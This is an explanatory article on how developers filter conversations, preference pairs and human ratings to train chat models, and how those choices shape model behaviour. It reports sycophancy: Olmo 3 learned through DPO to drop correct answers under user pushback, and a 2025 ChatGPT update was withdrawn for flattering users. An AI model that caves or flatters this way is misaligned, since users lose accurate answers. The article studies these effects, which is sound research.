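# Selecting high-quality conversations to train language models, and how the selection shapes their behaviour

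## How selecting conversations trains a model

Companies that build chat models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have far more conversations available than they train on. The full set, called the pool, can include chats with real users, prompts from paid contractors and responses from other models. Developers select the conversations they consider good, using human raters, automated scores or simple rules such as deleting duplicates, and train the model on those. Two developers who select differently from the same pool will get different models. One model may be wordier than the other, or quicker to give way when a user objects.

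One example can illustrate every stage of training. A user asks what to do about a potted basil plant whose leaves are turning yellow. Response A reads: "The usual cause is too much water. Push a finger into the soil, and if it feels damp, wait before watering again." Response B reads: "Great question! Basil is a wonderful herb, and yellow leaves can have many causes. With a little care yours will soon be thriving." Response B is friendly but, unlike A, gives the user almost no useful information or advice.

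### The training stages

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer has a neural network predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, much of it web pages, and adjusts the network to improve its predictions. The resulting model writes fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given the basil question, it might add another gardening question, because one question often follows another on a forum page.

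In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects prompts with example responses and trains the model to reproduce the responses. If response A is in the set, each pass makes A's words a little more probable after the basil question. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on these methods, developers usually train the model to reproduce only the assistant's text, so it learns how to respond and not how to ask. If a conversation has several turns (a turn is one message, by the user or the model), the developer can train on every response or only on the last. With every response included, the model also learns from the mediocre opening of a conversation selected for its excellent ending.

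Telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one, and the next stage relies on that. A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A rater who reads both basil answers would probably choose A. The marks are only relative, and Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the responses may all be wrong, with the chosen one just less wrong than the others.

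A reward model turns many such pairs into a scoring rule. It is usually a language model with an altered last layer, so that it gives out one number, r, for a prompt and response. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the formula predicts that raters will pick A 82% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted choices fit the recorded ones as well as possible. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, adding 10 to both would not change the prediction, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning by itself.

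In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chat model toward responses that score well. Answers to the basil question that resemble A become more common. A penalty keeps the model close to its SFT starting point, because the reward model predicts raters' preferences reliably only on text similar to its training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI work that set the pattern for this method. The datasets were quite small, with about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion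 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply the Bradley-Terry formula directly to the pairs, using the change in the model's own probability of writing a response as the score. Each step makes A more likely and B less likely, and gives more weight to pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

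Rejection sampling goes back to plain SFT, but on responses that have won a contest. The developer takes a set of prompts, has the current model write several responses to each, scores them all with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the best. Lambert calls it one of the most widely used and least documented methods in the field, and gives a worked example with five prompts and four responses each. Let the basil question be the fifth:

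| Prompt | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 (basil) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Taking the best response to each prompt keeps scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best scores overall keeps 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which includes two responses to prompt 3 and none to the basil question. The second rule therefore selects topics as well as answers. It is also less reliable, because it compares scores across prompts. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to all the scores for one prompt leaves every Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged, so we cannot tell from pairwise data alone whether 0.6 on basil is worse than 0.7 on another prompt.

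### Four points of selection

A developer can select users, conversations, responses or pairs. The table follows an invented pool of 10,000 conversations from 1,000 users through all four.

| Point of selection | What goes in | Example of a rule | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 conversations | Drop automated accounts, cap the heaviest users | 2,500 | 7,500 conversations |
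| Conversations | 7,500 conversations | Drop duplicates, personal data and broken-off chats | 3,500 | 4,000 conversations |
| Responses | 16,000 new responses, four per conversation | Keep the best of each four if it clears a minimum score | 13,000 | 3,000 responses for SFT |
| Pairs | 4,000 pairs, best against worst of each four | Drop pairs whose two scores nearly tie | 1,600 | 2,400 pairs for DPO |

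Of the original conversations, 30% supply an SFT example and 24% supply a preference pair. Small differences in how often filters keep conversations from different groups compound over successive filters. If each of four filters keeps 90% of one group's conversations and 80% of another's, 66% of the first group remains and 41% of the second.

Real filters are much like the invented ones. Ouyang and colleagues allowed at most 200 prompts per user, removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, and screened out personal information. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), which covers a more recent open model from the Chinese developer StepFun, describes rules against endless repetition and harmful content, specialized models that catch unnatural mixing of languages, and a search for leaked test questions. This filtering left 871,000 samples for SFT.

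### Learning from examples and learning from contrasts

SFT can't separate what the developer liked about an example from everything else in it. Suppose a rater keeps a thousand plant-care answers for their sound advice, and nine hundred of them open with "Great question!" The model will learn both the advice and the opening. In preference training, the model learns from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. If both open the same way equally often, the model learns little about openings. But it will learn to write longer answers if the chosen ones are longer on average, even if nobody intended that.

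In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) isolated this using a trait that is easy to count, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They took a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 headings per answer and trained copies of it on responses with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with nine headings | 24.6 |
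| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with two | 2.9 |
| DPO, three chosen over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two chosen over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three chosen over three | 6.1 |

The same three-heading answers lowered the heading count when used as SFT examples, but raised it to 81 when used as the preferred responses in pairs, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. No response in the data had close to 81 headings. The pairs only favoured more headings over fewer, and training kept raising the count. SFT doesn't copy its examples exactly either, as the jump from nine to 24.6 shows. In this toy case, the two responses differ by design in one respect. Ordinary pairs differ in dozens of ways, so an increase this extreme should be rare.

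The same split appears with general quality. Geng and colleagues took UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs, and removed every response written by a model about as strong as the small Llama or stronger. They then trained a larger Llama model that had averaged 63.9 on eight standard tests. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average to 56.1. DPO on the full pairs, in which the same mediocre responses were preferred to worse ones, raised it to 64.5. The gain from DPO was slight, but the gap between the two methods was 8.4 points. Response quality is therefore the right test for an SFT example but an incomplete one for a preference pair, where the rejected response matters as much as the chosen one.

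A model can also learn a trait from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses when no single pair shows it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, dropped a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, although they found no example of caving in the preference data. In about half of the pairs, the chosen response came from a large model and the rejected one from a tiny model, and the large model caved far more often in tests. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, which fell to 0.6% when the chosen and rejected labels were swapped. SFT on the chosen responses from the full preference set raised the rate less than half as much as DPO did.

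### Dropping, ranking, relabelling and reweighting

"Filtering" loosely refers to four different operations. Deleting response B removes it from the training data. Ranking B below A keeps it there as the rejected half of a pair, so the model still learns from it. Relabelling changes only the label on a response, as in the swapped-label test on Olmo 3. Reweighting changes only how much a response counts, for instance by showing it to the model twice. Meta tried a milder version for Llama 2's reward model, which was trained to put a wider gap between two responses' scores when raters had expressed a strong preference. According to Lambert, Meta removed this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits.

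The operations have different effects. Dropping every gushing answer removes the examples of gushing but doesn't train the model against it. Ranking gushing answers below plain ones does, but it can overshoot, as the heading experiment shows.

### Who writes the data, and what companies disclose

In OpenAI's 2022 work, contractors wrote the example responses by hand, but that practice has largely ended. Lambert reports that strong models now write better SFT responses than most people can supply at scale, though people are still needed for the hardest tasks. For preference pairs, the leading laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive asset, even though as of 2026 each one costs about a dollar or more and a comparison from a language model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisier than model judgments but less biased. Bias is worse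 for selection because noise tends to average out over many pairs and bias does not.

Olmo 3's training data is an example of a current mixture. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes three training steps: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The SFT stage uses 2.1 million examples. About 302,000 of them come from WildChat, a public collection of real people's chats with ChatGPT, according to the breakdown reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). For half of the preference pairs, GPT-4.1 was the LLM judge (a language model prompted to compare responses) and picked winners and losers from the output of 23 open models.

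Nobody outside the largest companies can write a similar account of their models. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found the filtering of preference data "very under-specified". The informative documents date mostly from 2022 and 2023 and describe basic steps: removing duplicates, discarding ties and the weakest preferences, and reviewing some SFT examples for quality. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on disclosure. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. They had changed the criteria and added companies, so the two averages are not directly comparable, but training data was among the most opaque topics in both years. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model released with both fully open human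 preference data and the methods used to collect it. Most public evidence on what selection does to a model therefore comes from open models trained on machine-made preferences, and these are usually much smaller than the commercial ones.

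## Choosing which users' conversations enter the pool

Developers have four main sources of conversations. For a company with a popular product, the biggest is production traffic, the everyday chats of its users. The second is conversations in which users have rated a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Contractors supply the third by writing prompts to order. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also pays contractors to rate real ChatGPT conversations. University groups and small developers have little traffic of their own and mostly use the fourth source, public collections. WildChat contains chats from people who let researchers publish them in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations from a website where visitors try out and compare chatbots.

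### Consent settings as filters

Whether a company may train on a chat depends mostly on the type of account and one privacy setting. OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* says the company trains on chats from ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans unless the user switches this off. Anthropic asks each user to decide. Its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required people on Claude's Free, Pro and Max plans to choose a setting by October 8, 2025 to keep using it, though the German news report *Opt-out required*, from heise, described the change as something users must object to. Google trains on Gemini chats while a setting called "Keep activity" is on. In March 2025, the setting, then under a different name, was on by default for adults, while under-18s had to turn it on themselves.

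The table gives the terms as of December 2026. The rows on personal accounts come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. The rows on organizations draw on the companies' terms for business customers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts | Trains on chats unless the user opts out | Trains on chats if the user allows it | Trains on chats while "Keep activity" is on |
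| Private mode | No training on temporary chats | No training on incognito chats | No training on temporary chats |
| User rates a response | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it | May use the feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, even with "Keep activity" off |
| Customers outside the pool by default | ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, and the API (OpenAI) | Claude for Work, Claude Gov and the API (Anthropic) | Business, education and public-sector customers of Workspace (Google) |
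| Those customers' feedback | API customers can opt in to sharing it | May train on it | No training of the models behind Workspace's AI features |

Companies use an API to build a model into their own products, so the exclusions cover a great deal of use. A question that a nurse asks through a hospital's ChatGPT for Healthcare account stays out of the pool by default, but the same question asked from a personal account can go in. The pool therefore leans toward what people ask on their own time and from personal accounts, although many will also use those accounts for office work.

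The settings also select among individuals. If people with medical or legal troubles opt out more often than people who want recipes, the pool tilts toward recipes before anyone has judged a single response. And because a rating overrides an opt-out, the opted-out users who remain in OpenAI's pool are there only for conversations that pleased or annoyed them enough to press a button. (Thumbs-up data also fed into a 2025 ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering users.)

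None of these settings is a complete off switch. Anthropic may use chats flagged for safety review, whatever the user chose, to train the models that detect misuse. Google's setting doesn't govern its use of chats to create anonymised data for improving its services. Timing matters as well. When a Claude user withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using that person's stored chats in future training, but they stay in any model already trained and any training run already under way, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

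### From 838,000 conversations to 301,000

Outsiders can't count what the companies' filters remove, but they can count what researchers filter out of WildChat. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, filtered WildChat to train a user simulator, a model that writes the user's side of a conversation so that developers can train an assistant without live users. In a study with 283 participants, an assistant trained against this simulator beat its untrained version 58% of the time. An assistant trained against an ordinary language model told to act like a user won 51% of the time, no better than chance.

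They applied three filters in order:

| Filter | Removed | Left | Keep rate of this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | | 837,989 | |
| Drop exact duplicates | 11,670 | 826,319 | 98.6% |
| Keep only English | 351,914 | 474,405 | 57.4% |
| Drop formulaic prompts | 173,009 | 301,396 | 63.5% |

After filtering, 36% of the conversations remain. The language filter accounts for about two-thirds of all removals. It made sense for this project because Suh and colleagues tested only English-speaking assistants and say that results in other languages are an open question. A developer who used the same filter for a general chat model would discard more than four in ten conversations without checking their quality.

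The third filter removes text that many people paste in, such as a popular WildChat template that instructs ChatGPT to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. It drops a conversation if the user's first message contains any run of seven words that appears more than 100 times across the collection. The rule takes little compute and doesn't assess content, so it can also drop ordinary requests. "Can you help me write an email" is seven words long, and a request that began this way would be dropped if a hundred others did too.

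Suh and colleagues ran the same filters on a later, larger version, WildChat-4.8M, and the filters' relative effects changed. The language filter again removed the most conversations of any filter (1,093,438), but the formulaic-prompt filter removed a larger share of those that reached it, keeping only 24%. Of the original 3,199,860 conversations, 247,830 (8%) remained, partly because 758,979 were already in the smaller collection. A filter's keep rate on one collection is therefore a poor guide to its keep rate on another, even within the same project.

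Both counts also start after WildChat had removed conversations that automatic detectors flagged as toxic. In the larger version, this removed 1.54 million conversations, more than the language filter did. The first row of the table may therefore already exclude people who write to a chatbot about abuse or sex, or who just swear at it.

### Rules about users

The filters above assess conversations one at a time. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Meta and Johns Hopkins University also assessed the users. They wanted to train a model on WildChat users' replies to ChatGPT. Their method needs a persona for each user, which is a language model's short summary of how that person likes questions answered.

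| Rule | Reason | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| English only | No specific reason given | Everyone who writes in another language |
| No Midjourney templates | Data quality and relevance | People who use ChatGPT to write image prompts this way |
| At least three conversations per user | Fewer don't show enough to infer a persona | One-time visitors, including those who got their answer and left |
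| At most 100 conversations per user | Heavier use often comes from programs sending low-quality instructions | Scripts, but also devoted human users |
| At most 10 turns per conversation | Longer ones lose focus and coherence | People in the middle of long drafts, lessons or debugging sessions |
| Meaningful feedback, as judged by a language model | The method learns from feedback | People who accept or abandon an answer without comment |

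The six rules select users who return often, but not too often, and who complain in English. Someone who asks once about yellowing basil, gets good advice and leaves fails two of the rules because they neither return nor complain.

Under their upper limit, Jin and colleagues drop every conversation from a user who has 101, whereas OpenAI's 2022 cap on prompts per user removed only the excess. The limit also depends on identifying users correctly. Suh and colleagues told WildChat users apart by hashed IP address, and if Jin and colleagues did the same, they could have mistaken a student residence behind one address for a single heavy user and excluded everyone in it.

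Some evidence favours drawing the data from many people. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users and another on an equal amount of data from ten users, and the first model did consistently better on held-out WildChat conversations. However, the ten were all heavy users, so the two datasets differed in the kind of user as well as the number.

The 10-turn limit seems inconsistent with the paper's own analysis. A turn here appears to mean a user's message and the answer to it. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were renewed attempts at the same task with some feedback added, a far higher share than in earlier turns. Dropping the longest conversations therefore removes some of those richest in the feedback the researchers were looking for. Long conversations may well be less coherent, but cutting them off at the tenth turn instead of deleting them would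 have kept the early feedback.

### Reading feedback out of the text

Few people press the buttons with an explanation attached, but many say in the chat what they didn't like. To find these remarks, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the user messages in WildChat's multi-turn conversations:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Same task again, with feedback | 26.5% |
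| Same task again, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise or thanks | 1.3% |

Satisfied users tend to stop typing, so they rarely write thanks. A pool built from written feedback will therefore contain mostly complaints and little direct evidence of what went right.

The 26.5% figure is probably too high. GPT-4o compared the user's first request with the later one without seeing the response in between, so it couldn't check whether there was anything to complain about. In one published example, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then how its social classes view the practice. Jin and colleagues count the second message as feedback because, they say, it reveals the perspective the user wanted, but it could just as well be the next question. A clearer case of feedback is the user who asked for a 2,000-word essay and then wrote "i said 2000 + word".

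*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) uses finer categories. A language model reads the whole conversation and marks the passages in which the user responds to an answer. Suppose the basil answer had recommended daily watering. The user might rephrase the question, correct the answer ("No, the soil is already soaked"), object without a correction ("That can't be right"), ask for clarification ("How damp is damp?") or say thanks.

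Written corrections contain more information than a thumbs-down. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took strong answers to hard questions and planted one error in each, for instance by cutting a condition from a database command so that it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the answers. It repaired 86.3% of them without feedback, 89.7% when told only that something was wrong (the equivalent of a thumbs-down), 92.8% when told what was wrong, and 95.6% when told how to fix it. The order is what one would expect, but the feedback was simulated, and the figures for the two vaguer kinds come from a smaller sample.

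Much of the feedback users give shouldn't change the answer for anybody else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model trained on that as a correction may start giving vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. They had a language model decide whether each piece of feedback from ordinary English chats would apply to all future users with the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86%, disagreed with 7% and lacked the knowledge to judge the rest.

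Jin and colleagues handle the same problem by keeping the personal wishes and labelling them. Each training example includes the user's persona, so the model can learn which kinds of users want which kinds of answers. Without these labels, a model trained on everyone's feedback at once would presumably drift toward longer answers, since the summaries of 5,000 WildChat users showed 50% preferring expansive answers and 36% concise ones. The drawback is that a language model must guess each persona from a handful of chats.

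### What training on feedback gained

Jin and colleagues turned feedback into preference pairs by having an 8-billion-parameter Llama model revise a response to address the user's complaint. They used the revision as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one. An LLM judge standing in for the user preferred the model's responses to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before DPO on these pairs and 52.0% of the time after.

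Most of that gain didn't depend on the feedback. A comparison model, trained in the same way on responses written from scratch without the complaint or the earlier answer, reached 46.3%, so the feedback accounted for about 6 of the 19.5 points. On AlpacaEval 2, a standard test of following instructions, the feedback added only half a point: the feedback model scored 35.2% and the comparison model 34.7%, up from 20.9% before training.

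Jin and colleagues may have weakened the signal when they prepared the data. They didn't want to train on ChatGPT's output, so they kept the users' messages from WildChat but replaced ChatGPT's responses with new ones written by Llama. As a result, a user's complaint about ChatGPT's answer followed an answer that the user had never seen. A developer using its own users' conversations wouldn't have this problem and might gain more.

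When Jin and colleagues used the revisions unfiltered, the gain on WildChat conversations was 2.5 points. It rose to 23.4 points when they used a reward model to discard revisions that scored below the original, along with pairs that looked low in quality. (These figures come from a separate comparison, so they don't match the 19.5.) Jin and colleagues attribute the smaller gain without filtering to vague prompts, harmful suggestions and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier request.

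Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) had already found the signal noisy in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, which studied feedback in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They tested whether it helps to use what the user said as well as whether the feedback was positive or negative. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written for testing, but not on WildBench, whose longer and harder questions come from real users. The WildBench result is more worrying because the feedback also came from real users.

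Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring is at fault. On 1,000 pieces of real feedback, Gemini 3 Flash resolved the user's issue in 89% of cases when it could read the feedback and in 70% when it couldn't. For a much smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet an LLM judge often preferred the versions written without feedback. Even when only the version written with feedback had solved the problem, the judge picked it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for the small model. On the planted errors, the versions written without feedback contained more stylistic changes and fewer substantive ones, and the judge seems to have favoured the stylistic changes.

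If that is right, a developer who tests feedback with an LLM judge could discard a useful source. But the figures for real chats are weak evidence. A language model judged whether each issue was resolved, and its agreement with a human annotator was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The test also favours feedback by design, since it measures whether a response did what the feedback requested, and only one of the two versions was produced with access to that request. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they didn't train a model. Jin and colleagues did, so the 6 points from their comparison are the better estimate for now, though an LLM judge did the scoring there too.

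## Recruiting, instructing and checking human raters

Many conversations contain no usable feedback from the user, so developers also pay people to judge responses. The developers have to decide whom to hire, what instructions to give and which ratings to trust.

### Screening

OpenAI's InstructGPT project, the 2022 work that set the pattern for RLHF, is still one of the best-documented examples. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues describe a screening test with four parts:

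| Task | How OpenAI judged it | Rough pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Flag sensitive text (toxic, sexual, violent, political and so on) | Agreement with the researchers | 75% |
| Rank several responses to the same prompt | Agreement with the researchers | 75% |
| Write responses to sensitive prompts | Researchers' marks from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Name the topics or cultural groups whose sensitive speech they could recognise | The candidate's own answer | None |

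The last part was a workaround, because OpenAI wanted a team that could spot offensive text about many different groups but couldn't legally hire people by demographic group. The pass marks were flexible, and the researchers used their judgment to make the final choice.

Meta's screening for its Llama 2 chat models was longer. According to *Llama 2* (2023), candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They then answered 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking and writing, and had to match Meta's criteria 80% of the time. Next, they graded and ranked more responses, and passed if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Finally, they wrote responses to at least six prompts for Meta to mark.

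Both companies therefore hired people who already judged responses much as their own staff did. According to Chalkidis, Anthropic instead picked the most prolific workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace in 2022 and did not filter them by agreement.

It isn't clear how much the screening achieved. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The figures give no sign that screening made raters more consistent with each other, though they don't show that it made them less consistent, because the two groups may have rated different material.

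After hiring, Meta also had content managers review the example responses that contractors wrote for SFT. They approved a response if it fitted the conversation, followed the prompt, was free of writing errors and broke no safety rule. They fixed small faults themselves and sent back anything worse with feedback. Meta found that data from different vendors could produce markedly different models, and concluded that developers need to check even purchased data. It also compared 180 human-written examples with the fine-tuned model's output and found the model's responses were often just as good. It stopped collecting SFT examples at 27,540 and moved its raters toward comparing responses.

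### Instructions

OpenAI told its raters to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained each word with examples. A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, without rambling. A truthful one corrects a false premise, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, "It's not totally clear" is a bad answer. A harmless one doesn't denigrate people or give bad real-world advice.

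The three goals can conflict, and OpenAI ranked them differently at different stages. Raters put helpfulness first when producing training data. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, unless one response was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. Raters could therefore prefer a useful answer with a moderate factual error over an alternative when producing the reward model's training data, but prefer the alternative in the final evaluations.

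OpenAI first asked raters whether a response was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to guess how somebody might use the text. It asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the response contained violent content or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. Raters could skip prompts they didn't understand and ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room, and OpenAI rewrote instructions that proved confusing. In 2022, as Chalkidis notes, Anthropic instead mostly let its raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping to gain diversity.

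Even a careful rater has to guess what the user wanted, because the rater didn't write the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues point out that this guess may be wrong.

### Formats

The developer also chooses the format of the raters' judgments. The table shows four common formats, using the basil answers from the first section, where A gives advice and B mostly gushes.

| Format | What the rater does | What the developer gets | Main weakness |
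|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Gives A a 6 out of 7 and B a 3 | A score for each response | One rater's 6 may be another's 4 |
| Pairwise choice | Picks A | One preference pair | No sign of whether A is any good |
| Ranking | Orders A, B and several others | Many pairs from one reading | The pairs overlap, so they add less than their number suggests |
| Rewriting | Edits B until it is useful | An SFT example, plus a pair with the edited version as the chosen response | Slow, and needs a good writer |

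OpenAI combined two of these. Raters scored each response from 1 to 7, answered the yes/no questions and then ranked the whole set. Because pairs from the same prompt overlap, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at once.

Meta chose pairwise comparison mainly because it allowed a wider variety of prompts. Raters wrote a prompt, picked one of two responses and marked how much better it was on a four-step scale. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons. On pairs marked "significantly better", Meta's helpfulness reward model picked the same response as the raters 81% of the time. On pairs marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", it did so 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Raters also agreed less with each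 other on the close pairs.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer, is easy to misread because some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of responses and agree on 75. If each picks the left-hand response half the time, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

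The correction for chance matters more when one answer is rare. Suppose two raters check 200 responses for harmful advice and each flags ten, but they have just five flagged responses in common. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%. They would be expected to agree on 90.5% by chance, so kappa is only 0.47, slightly lower than in the first example.

If we treat the InstructGPT comparisons as balanced two-way choices, 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.45. Kappa was lower in the earlier *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where Scale AI's workers picked the best of four responses, so chance agreement was 25%. They matched the researchers 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a sentiment task, giving kappas of roughly 0.28 and 0.17.

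Two statistics related to kappa appear below. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and Gwet's AC1 is less sensitive to rare answers. All three equal 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, but they define chance differently, so an AC1 of 0.6 and a kappa of 0.6 aren't equivalent. None of them measures accuracy, because raters who make the same mistake still count as agreeing.

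### Voting, discussion and removal

With several ratings per response, a developer can take the majority. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

So the majority of three raters is right 78.4% of the time, and the majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. But the money spent on three ratings per response would buy single ratings on three times as many responses.

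Majority voting can help less in practice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, found that single raters agreed with researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time. If each rater had independently been right 72% of the time, the majority should have been right about 81% of the time. Shared mistakes could explain the shortfall, but so could inconsistency among the researchers, who agreed with each other on only 65% to 80% of comparisons.

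Voting can't correct a bias that raters share, and it can make the result worse. Suppose a wrong answer sounds so confident that each rater has only a 40% chance of rejecting it. A majority of three raters will reject it 35% of the time, and a majority of 25 only 15% of the time.

Testing on new raters helps only if they don't share the bias. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the left-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, not far below the 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. The models had therefore learned mostly preferences that the raters shared, which would include any bias toward confident prose.

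Discussion is another way to settle differences. Researchers on the summarization project agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had talked over. Discussion made them much more consistent, though the more persuasive person isn't always right. In typical adjudication, two people rate each item separately and a senior rater decides where they differ. To save money, the developer can do this for a sample and use single ratings for the rest.

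Projects must also decide which raters to drop. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two standard tests, whether a rater agrees with other raters and whether the rater agrees with experts. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), which studies how long everyday events and states last, admitted only workers with approval rates above 95% on earlier jobs, required at least five seconds per task and collected five ratings for each. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate every worker's competence, deleted all the work of the lowest scorer and measured agreement again. The final alpha averaged 0.68.

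Removing the raters who disagree most tends to raise agreement even if they were right, so that figure should be read with caution. On the summarization project, leaving out the workers with poorer agreement didn't help. *REALM* (2026) proposes a less drastic method for SFT than removing raters. According to the paper, most developers take a majority vote and discard the record of who gave which answer. REALM keeps that record, estimates each rater's expertise during training and gives unreliable raters less influence.

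### What raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for rating mistakes that careful raters would share. They hired native English speakers with perfect approval records. One group checked responses for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Another group scored the same responses overall from 1 to 5.

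Refusals lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors or misstatements of what the user had supplied. So a developer who collects only overall scores will tend to reward wrong answers over refusals.

Hosking and colleagues included some responses written for a different prompt, and raters marked these down more than 97% of the time, which suggests they were paying attention. But raters also judged these responses to contain more factual errors, although moving a response to another prompt doesn't make it less true. They seem to have formed a low opinion of the whole response and let it affect how they judged the details. Agreement was also lower for factual errors (an AC1 of 0.64) than for refusals (0.94), presumably because checking facts takes more work than spotting a refusal.

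In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models sound authoritative and persuasive, or cautious and uncertain. Paid raters looked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type. The raters missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in the cautious responses than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, partly because the cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims.

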